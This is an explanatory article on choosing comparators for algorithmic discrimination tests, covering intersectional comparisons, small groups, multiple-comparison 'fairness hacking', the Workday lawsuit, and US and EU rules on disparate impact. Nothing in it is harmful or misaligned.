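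Software toolkits often reduce the conditional figures to a single number. Amazon's SageMaker Clarify, for example, averages them, weighting each by the number of people at that value of *Z*. Opposite disparities can then cancel out. The invented lender approves men more often at low credit scores and women more often at high ones. Its disparities are about 13 points and −10 points, but their weighted average is under 2, so a tester should publish the separate figures as well.

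Wachter and colleagues intend the statistic as consistent evidence for judges to interpret, not as an automatic verdict. This limit is sensible because the calculation does not determine whether tenure belongs in *Z*.

### Who is the comparator for a Black woman?

Someone who belongs to two disadvantaged groups has several possible comparators. Suppose a hiring tool selects 60% of white men, 50% of white women, 50% of Black men and 44% of Black women, with 100 applicants in each group.

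| Comparators for Black women | Their selection rate | Impact ratio | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 60% | 0.73 | Combined disadvantage of race and sex |
| White women | 50% | 0.88 | Racial disadvantage among women |
| Black men | 50% | 0.88 | Sex disadvantage among Black applicants |
| Everyone else | 53.3% | 0.83 | Disadvantage relative to the rest of the pool |

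Only the comparison with white men gives a ratio below four-fifths. Testing sex and race separately gives a ratio of 0.85 both times (47% against 55%), so an auditor who ran only those two tests would report no problem.

The comparison with white men does not show that Black women face any disadvantage beyond the separate ones of race and sex. White women and Black men each have a selection rate ten points below white men's. If those two gaps simply added up, the tool would select 40% of Black women, but it selects 44%. Black women still have the lowest rate, and a tester who wants to measure their full disadvantage should compare them with white men. Comparing them with white women and Black men helps to find where that disadvantage comes from.

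In other cases, the harm falls only on people who belong to two groups at once. General Motors hired no Black women at its St Louis plant before 1964, and in the 1970s it laid off workers by seniority, so the Black women lost their jobs. In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors* (1976), a federal court refused to let five of them sue as Black women. It found no sex discrimination because the company had hired white women before 1964, and suggested that the five join a race discrimination case that also involved Black men. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw used this decision in a 1989 article that introduced the term "intersectionality". A test that compares women with men or Black people with white people can miss such harm completely, because the better treatment of white women and Black men raises the averages for women and for Black people.

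### Harm on each ground or on the combination

Alvarez and Ruggieri turn the legal distinction into two tests for use with counterfactual situation testing, which compares refusals near a complainant with refusals near the person the causal model says she would have been:

- **Multiple discrimination:** the refusal gap exceeds the accepted limit for *each* protected characteristic, tested separately. A non-white woman must have a gap as a woman and another as a non-white person.
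- **Intersectional discrimination:** the refusal gap exceeds the limit for one new characteristic, which is 1 for people who belong to all the protected groups and 0 for everyone else. A non-white woman's comparators are then white men, white women and non-white men together.

They applied both to the roughly 1,830 non-white women in the law school records. The table shows how many of them each test flagged with the ordinary method and the counterfactual one.

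| Neighbours in each group | Each ground, ordinary | Combination, ordinary | Each ground, counterfactual | Combination, counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5 | 14 | 8 | 130 |
| 50 | 12 | 17 | 20 | 148 |
| 100 | 19 | 24 | 20 | 160 |
| 250 | 24 | 29 | 40 | 199 |

Alvarez and Ruggieri conclude that a legal system which recognizes only multiple discrimination will miss intersectional cases. Their results support the narrower conclusion that requiring harm on every ground is very strict. With 15 neighbours, the women flagged only by the combination test had a large gap in refusal rates on race (93% and 23%) but almost none on sex (96% and 94%), so they failed the stricter test, which requires harm on both.

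Most of these women might have succeeded with a claim of race discrimination alone. The race test flagged 7.3% of all non-white applicants, and the combination test flagged 7.1% of non-white women. The similarity is unsurprising, because "everyone else" in these records is 92% white. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of a harm specific to non-white women, such as the one at General Motors. A tester looking for such a harm would need to compare non-white women separately with white women and with non-white men.

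The two tests also differ in how they account for chance. To count a case of multiple discrimination as statistically significant, Alvarez and Ruggieri require each of the two gaps to be significant at the 2.5% level instead of 5%. This correction is appropriate when one significant result out of several is enough for a finding. Here both gaps must be significant, which already makes a false alarm less likely, so the correction makes an already strict test stricter. The correction cannot explain the main difference between the tests, because the table counts every case, significant or not.

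### Small groups

Each additional characteristic divides the pool into smaller groups. Suppose the invented bank had received 20 applications from women and 20 from men, and approved 9 and 12. The ratio would still be 0.75, but a gap that large would arise by chance about a third of the time. With 100,000 people in each group, however, selection rates of 50% and 49% differ by far more than chance would produce, even though the ratio is 0.98. Under the 1978 guideline, a ratio below four-fifths may mean little if the numbers are small, and a smaller difference can still matter if it is statistically and practically significant.

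Using the group with the highest selection rate as the reference makes small groups more of a problem, because the highest rate is often partly luck. If a tool gave every applicant a 50% chance of selection, whatever their race or sex, and there were ten groups of 20 applicants, the luckiest group would typically have about 13 people selected and the unluckiest about 7. That is a ratio of 0.54, so the tool would usually fail the four-fifths rule even though every applicant had the same chance. With 2,000 people in each group, the typical ratio would be about 0.93.

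When a category makes up less than 2% of the people in the data, New York City lets auditors leave it out of the ratios, though they must still report its size and selection rate. A percentage is a poor way to set this limit, and a minimum number of people would work better. The 2% rule keeps a group of 20 in a pool of 1,000, where the ratio is mostly noise, but lets an auditor drop a group of 15,000 in a pool of a million, where the ratio would be very reliable.

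Small groups also make it harder to find good matches. In the law school test, 250 neighbours are about one in seven of the non-white women but one in eighty of everyone else, so the matches among non-white women must include people much less similar to the complainant. Merging all non-white applicants into one category, as Alvarez and Ruggieri did, gives the tester more people, but a tool that favours Asian women and penalizes Black women may then appear neutral. Collecting several years of decisions is a better remedy if the tool has not changed. If it has, or if the records are still too few, the tester should report the counts with a confidence interval and say that the test is inconclusive, rather than treat a wide interval as evidence that the tool is fair.

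### The federal retreat in the United States

On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, making it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" and directing agencies to give its enforcement low priority. In December 2025, the Justice Department repealed its rules against disparate impact in federally funded programmes.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination, has followed the same policy. It deleted its guidance on measuring the adverse impact of hiring algorithms, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* notes. In September 2025 it told staff to close pending charges that relied only on disparate impact. In July 2026 it voted to stop requiring companies to report the demographics of their workforces, according to News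 Radio 920's *EEOC Votes To End Workplace Diversity Reporting Rule* (2026). Outsiders will therefore have less information for comparing groups.

In October 2026 the EEOC announced a vote to rescind its 2012 guidance on arrest and conviction records, which addressed the choice of pool. In that guidance, the EEOC used national arrest and conviction rates as evidence that excluding people with criminal records has a racial impact. It treated an employer's applicant data with caution because people with records may not apply to a company known for rejecting them.

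Disparate impact remains part of Title VII, where Congress wrote it in 1991, and individuals can still sue under it. The Montgomery County case concerns intentional discrimination under the Constitution, but Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* suggests that the ruling could affect how disparate impact works in employment.

### Mobley v. Workday

The most prominent private case is Derek Mobley's suit against Workday, whose software employers use to process job applications. Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through the software without success. The court let him pursue a disparate impact claim but rejected his claim that Workday intended to discriminate, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026).

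The plaintiffs allege harm to Black applicants, women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. In June 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not added it through the right procedure, as Insurance Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports. The other claims call for separate comparisons by race, sex, age and disability. Mobley belongs to three of the groups, but the case does not depend on comparing people who share all three characteristics with everyone else. His original complaint proposed a class of people who were African American, over 40 "and/or" disabled, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, so belonging to one group was enough.

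In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed applicants over 40 to join a collective action. Workday had objected that the applicants' qualifications varied too much for them to be similarly situated, according to the law firm DWT (2025). The court found that using Workday's system to score, sort, rank or screen people was a single policy that could affect all the applicants. Here "similarly situated" means subject to the same policy. The Eleventh Circuit's test for an individual's comparator is much stricter, requiring a match in all material respects.

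The pool remains in dispute. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to refuse the wider classes. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that for most of the 15,000 there is no evidence that its AI features ever scored them, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data contained no ages. If Workday is right about the data, the expert's analysis cannot show how people over 40 fared against younger applicants. Lin will hear the arguments on March 9, 2027.

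Workday also points out that the plaintiffs report the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. Comparing these two groups of employers may be a better test than any single success rate. If the gap in success rates between Black and white applicants is larger at employers that use a feature than at similar employers that do not, the feature may be responsible for the difference. The tester would also have to choose whether to count people or applications, since someone like Mobley is one person who submitted more than 100 applications.

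### The European position

The EU directives that prohibit indirect discrimination require a "particular disadvantage" but set no numerical threshold like the four-fifths guideline. Wachter and colleagues write that courts decide case by case who belongs to the disadvantaged and comparator groups and how much disparity is too much. They regard this flexibility as deliberate and valuable, but warn that it has produced contradictory tests and uneven protection, and that it could let designers pick whichever measure favours their system.

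An early European Court of Justice case on how to compare groups, *Seymour-Smith* (1999), concerned a British rule that employees could complain of unfair dismissal only after two years with their employer. The court said the best approach was to compare the proportions of men able and unable to meet the rule with the same proportions among women. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met it. The court thought these figures did not appear to show a considerable difference, but added that a smaller gap could count if it persisted for a long time. The women's rate was 0.89 times the men's, which would also pass the US guideline. But the women's rate of failing to meet the rule was 1.38 times the men's, the same ratio as for refusals at the invented bank.

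EU law has been stricter about combined grounds than the intersectional test. David Parris, a gay lecturer in Ireland, could not obtain a survivor's pension for his partner because the scheme required a marriage or civil partnership before the age of 60, and Irish law did not recognize civil partnerships until he was over 60. In *Parris v Trinity College Dublin* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice found no discrimination based on sexual orientation or age alone, and held that combining the two grounds could not create a claim. The EU's 2023 directive on pay transparency does recognize discrimination based on sex combined with another ground, but it covers only pay. Member states had until June 2026 to put it into national law. In other disputes, Alvarez and Ruggieri note, lawyers tend to advise complainants to rely on their strongest single ground, which for most of the non-white women in their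 study would have been race.

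## Running one test with several comparators

A tester can run every defensible comparison on the same records to see how much the verdict depends on the choice of comparator.

*Which Effect of Race?* (Leavitt, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which Zárate and colleagues played campaign speeches to Hispanic adults in the United States. The candidate was either Hispanic or Anglo (non-Hispanic white), and in some versions spoke a little Spanish with an American or a native accent. Listeners rated the candidate on a scale from 0 to 1.

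| Candidate | American accent | Native accent |
|---|---|---|
| Anglo | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Hispanic | 0.49 | 0.62 |

If the two candidates must have the same accent, ethnicity makes no detectable difference (−0.01, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.03). In real campaigns for the House of Representatives, however, 96% of the Anglo candidates who advertised in Spanish had an American accent, and 83% of the Hispanic ones had a native accent. Leavitt weighted the ratings by those shares:

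$$(0.17 \times 0.49 + 0.83 \times 0.62) - (0.96 \times 0.49 + 0.04 \times 0.63) \approx 0.10$$

The interval for this gap runs from 0.04 to 0.15, so the same experiment now shows a preference for Hispanic candidates. Leavitt argues this is a real effect of ethnicity if speaking native Spanish is part of what makes someone Hispanic. But the voters liked the native accent just as much in an Anglo candidate, so a sceptic could say they were responding only to the accent. Someone who saw only one of the two results could not weigh these readings. Leavitt suggests researchers either report several comparisons or commit to one and defend it.

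### A working procedure

For a discrimination test, the steps could be these:

1. State the claim and its legal basis.
2. Before seeing any results, list the comparators that suit the claim and give a reason for each. List the rejected ones too.
3. Fix the details, such as the matching set, the largest acceptable distance, the causal model and the size of gap that would matter.
4. Check overlap. This requires only people's features and protected characteristics, so the tester can do it without looking at the decisions.
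5. Run every comparison on the list.
6. Report all the results, with their uncertainty and the number of people each comparison leaves out. Label any comparison added later as exploratory.

The second step is the hardest, but testers can sometimes use a published standard. In an example Leavitt describes from American health care, the Institute of Medicine, an advisory body, defined a disparity as a racial or ethnic difference in the quality of care that does not come from factors such as clinical need or patients' preferences. Researchers who follow this definition match Black and white patients on health but not on income. Anyone who disagrees with that choice can argue with the definition, which existed before the researchers saw their results.

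### The bank's results in one table

The tester of the invented bank has two claims to examine: direct discrimination against Anna, and indirect discrimination against women through the tenure rule.

| Comparator | Result | What it supports | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben, with Anna's income and tenure | No difference | The bank's defence against the direct claim | Whether counting tenure is fair |
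| Carl, with her income and twice her tenure | Difference | The claim that tenure cost Anna the loan | That her sex did |
| David, Anna's counterpart in the causal model | Difference | The indirect claim, if the model is right | That the bank treats equally placed men better |
| All male applicants | 45% against 60% (*z* about 3.0) | The claim that the bank's rule disadvantages women as a group | Why, or whether the rule is justified |
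| Men with similar job tenure | No difference | The claim that tenure accounts for the group gap | Whether the bank may count tenure |
| Men who would repay | 54% against 70% (*z* about 2.9) | The claim that the bank refuses reliable women more often than reliable men | That the bank uses sex in its decisions |

Some comparisons matter more than others, so it would be a mistake to decide the case by counting the rows four to two. The comparison with Ben matters most for the direct claim, and Anna loses that claim. The indirect claim is much stronger. Women as a group do worse, tenure accounts for the gap, and the bank cannot easily defend its rule as a way to find reliable borrowers when the rule turns away so many reliable women. The bank could still try to show from its repayment records that no fairer rule would work as well.

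The comparisons also differ in uncertainty. The bank's formula involves no chance, so Ben's and Carl's results are exact. David's is exact only if the causal model is right. For the group comparisons, the 95% interval runs from 5 to 25 points across all applicants and from 5 to 27 points among those who would repay. These two results come from largely the same people, so neither independently confirms the other.

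A finding of no difference should also be reported with an interval. Among people with similar tenure, the interval extends about nine points either side of zero, so the records do not rule out a five-point gap.

### When people have no comparator

A comparison covers only the people for whom the tester can find a match. Signs of missing overlap between the groups are long distances between complainants and their nearest matches, complainants with no match within the maximum distance, and propensity scores (here, the chance of being a woman) near 0 or 1.

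According to *Matching Methods for Causal Inference* (2010), most studies discard people whose scores fall outside the range found in the other group. *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (2024) describes a stricter rule that keeps only scores between 0.1 and 0.9. If the invented bank's tester matches only on whether tenure is above five years, the scores are 0.67 and 0.36, so overlap is not a problem.

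Matching on more features can leave many people without a comparator. Strittmatter and Wunsch (2021), in *The Gender Pay Gap Revisited with Big Data*, studied the pay of 1.7 million employees in Switzerland. When they required a match on every recorded feature, 89% of women in the private sector and 70% in the public sector had no comparable man. Occupation is probably a large part of the reason, since 23% of the women in the private sector but only 3% of the men there worked in occupations that were more than three-quarters female. A later version of the study, cited by Flachaire and Picard (2025) in *Double Machine Learning for Inequality Decompositions*, found that 55% of private-sector women had no match even when using only the ten features that best explain men's pay.

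Testers usually drop the people who have no match. Flachaire and Picard point out that this either changes the population under study or amounts to assuming that the people dropped face no discrimination. Suppose the invented bank's tester matches on occupation and age, and 40 of the 200 women have no comparable man. The bank approved 10 of those 40. It approved 50% of the other 160 women and 55% of the men comparable to them.

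| Treatment of the 40 women | Estimated gap | Women it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 5 points | 160 |
| Assume no gap among them | 4 points | 200 |
| Estimate that the bank would approve 45% of men like them | 8 points | 200 |
| Allow any approval rate for such men, from 0% to 100% | −1 to 19 points | 200 |

The 45% in the third row would come from extrapolation. The tester fits a pattern to the men in the records, for example a steady rise in approvals with age, and extends it to ages or occupations with no men. This assumes that the pattern continues, which the tester cannot confirm from the records. The range in the last row needs no such assumption, but it is too wide to be much use. *A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap* (2025) proposes a middle option, calculating how irregular the pattern would have to be for the main finding to fail. Readers can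 then judge whether that much irregularity is plausible.

Dropping people from the sample can still be the best choice. *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (2026) checked statistical estimates against a real experiment. Its cut-offs removed 32% of the sample, but keeping everyone made the estimates somewhat too high. The estimates from the reduced sample were more trustworthy, though they covered fewer people. In a discrimination test, the people removed may be the ones with the strongest complaint. When Strittmatter and Wunsch kept only comparable employees, the unexplained pay gap shrank by 6% to 50%, depending on the method. The smaller gap describes women who have male counterparts and doesn't show how employers pay women in jobs that few men do.

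The tester should therefore describe the people left out. *Hierarchical Bias-Driven Stratification for Interpretable Causal Effect Estimation* (2024) notes that excluding people by propensity score hides who they are. "Forty women, mostly care workers under 30" is more informative than "everyone with a score above 0.9". Another option is to report how much of the gap comes from these people. *Advancing Distribution Decomposition Methods Beyond Common Supports* (2024) does this for racial differences in wealth by splitting the gap into parts that arise inside and outside the region of overlap.

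Flachaire and Picard favour David Neumark's 1988 method, which compares each person with the average for all women and men who share their features. This average always exists, so the tester needs no extrapolation. But where nearly all of those people are women, it is almost the same as the women's average. If an employer underpays 95 women relative to 5 men in the same job, each woman's pay will look close to normal. Flachaire and Picard prove that if the true gap is the same for everyone, this method always gives a smaller unexplained gap than the other standard methods, so it is risky to use it as the only comparison in a discrimination test.

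### A feature missing from the records

A decision-maker can answer almost any finding by saying it considered a feature the tester did not see. A sensitivity analysis calculates how important that feature would have to be to explain the finding.

Suppose the tester has the bank's decisions but not its formula. The bank responds to the 16-point gap among people who would repay by saying that it also looked at savings. If savings help women and men equally, they can explain a gap of

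$$(q_m - q_w) \times b$$

where $q_m$ and $q_w$ are the shares of these men and women who have savings, and *b* is the amount by which savings raise the chance of approval. If *b* is 40 points, savings explain the whole gap only if they are 40 points more common among the men, for example 70% against 30%. But if they are just 13 points more common, they explain about 5 points, and chance could account for the rest.

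Tenure, which is recorded, is a useful benchmark for savings. Among people who would repay, men are 27 points more likely to have long tenure, and long tenure raises the approval rate by 60 points, so tenure accounts for a difference of about 16 points in approval rates (0.27 × 60). To explain the gap, savings would have to matter about as much as tenure. The bank could show whether they do by producing its savings data, but the tester would then have to decide whether to match on savings at all.

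Sometimes a tester knows the direction of the error but not its size. The Swiss data did not include actual work experience. Strittmatter and Wunsch reason that this omission makes employers look worse than they are, because experience raises pay and women have less of it on average. A missing feature can also hide discrimination. Leaving out savings would do so if the women who applied had larger savings than the men and the bank still approved fewer of them.

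### Choosing a comparator to get a verdict

A company that wants a test to find no discrimination can keep adding features to the matching set until the gap disappears. At the invented bank, adding tenure is enough. Each extra feature also leaves fewer people with a match and widens the confidence interval, so a gap can stop being statistically significant without getting any smaller. Someone who wants to find discrimination can try different reference groups, distances and numbers of neighbours until one shows a gap. If a tool is fair and an expert makes 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Comparisons that use the same records overlap, so the real chance is usually lower, but it can still be far above 5%.

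In *Fairness Hacking*, Meding and Hagendorff (2023) give the example of a model that predicted how much medical care Americans would use. Of 12 fairness measures, 8 pointed to bias against Black people and 4 to bias against white people, so an analyst could have published whichever suited their argument. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) notes that developers can produce the same effect by accident if they tune a model too closely to one measure.

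The simplest correction for multiple tests is Bonferroni's, which divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. With three group comparisons at the invented bank, a result needs a *p*-value below 0.017 instead of 0.05. The whole-pool and repayment gaps both meet this threshold, and they would still be significant if the tester had made 13 comparisons.

This correction protects a fair decision-maker against false alarms, but a company could also use it to hide a real gap. In Meding and Hagendorff's data, the gap in equal opportunity between Black and white people was 12.1 points, with an interval from 0.3 to 23.8. Correcting for all 134 yes-or-no attributes in the data widened the interval to between −9.3 and 33.4, which includes zero. The gap in error rates also stopped being significant, but the gap in overall prediction rates remained significant. A company worried about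 a complaint of race discrimination could therefore test a hundred irrelevant attributes so that, after correction, the racial gap is no longer significant. The tester should correct only for the comparisons relevant to the claim, and should publish the uncorrected intervals as well.

Advance registration works against abuse in both directions. The tester deposits a dated plan with a neutral party before seeing the results, and anyone can later compare it with the report. But registration does not show that the chosen comparator is a good one. It is also weak protection if the company has studied its own records for years, because it can register a comparison it already knows it will pass. A better plan would apply to decisions the company has not yet made, or would let the complainant add comparators.

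Some tests give the analyst another choice because they randomly split the records into one set for training a model and another for testing it. An analyst who dislikes the result can draw a new split. *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* (2024) proves that a test based on many random splits is harder to manipulate than a test based on one.

Meding and Hagendorff hesitate to recommend reporting every fairness measure, because contradictory results can make fairness seem merely relative. They would rather researchers report only the measures they can justify and explain why they dismiss any others. This fits with Leavitt's advice if the tester first lists the justified comparators and then reports the results for all of them.

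### What regulators ask testers to report

The EU's AI Act comes close to a reporting rule for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in recruitment and credit scoring. Their technical documentation must include the metrics used to measure potentially discriminatory impacts (Meding, 2025, *It's complicated*). This provision does not specify a comparator or a number of comparisons. The Act leaves much of the detail to technical standards, which the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write.

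In *Legal Protection Against Algorithmic Discrimination in Europe*, a December 2025 report for the Council of Europe, Xenidis listed questions that equality bodies should ask about those standards, including which metrics and thresholds the standards use, how they define protected groups, and whether they cover discrimination on combined grounds. The draft standards were not public at the time. Xenidis also stressed that following them creates a presumption of compliance only with the AI Act, not with discrimination law. A bank could therefore document its test correctly and still lose a case like Anna's.

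For hiring tools, New York City instead fixes the reference group in advance. An employer there cannot choose a flattering benchmark, but it also doesn't have to publish any other comparison. A rule that required only the name of the metric would be easier to exploit. Anna's bank could report "conditional demographic parity" and a gap of zero without disclosing that tenure was the condition. Readers would learn this only if the rule also required the bank to list the features it matched on and give a reason for each.
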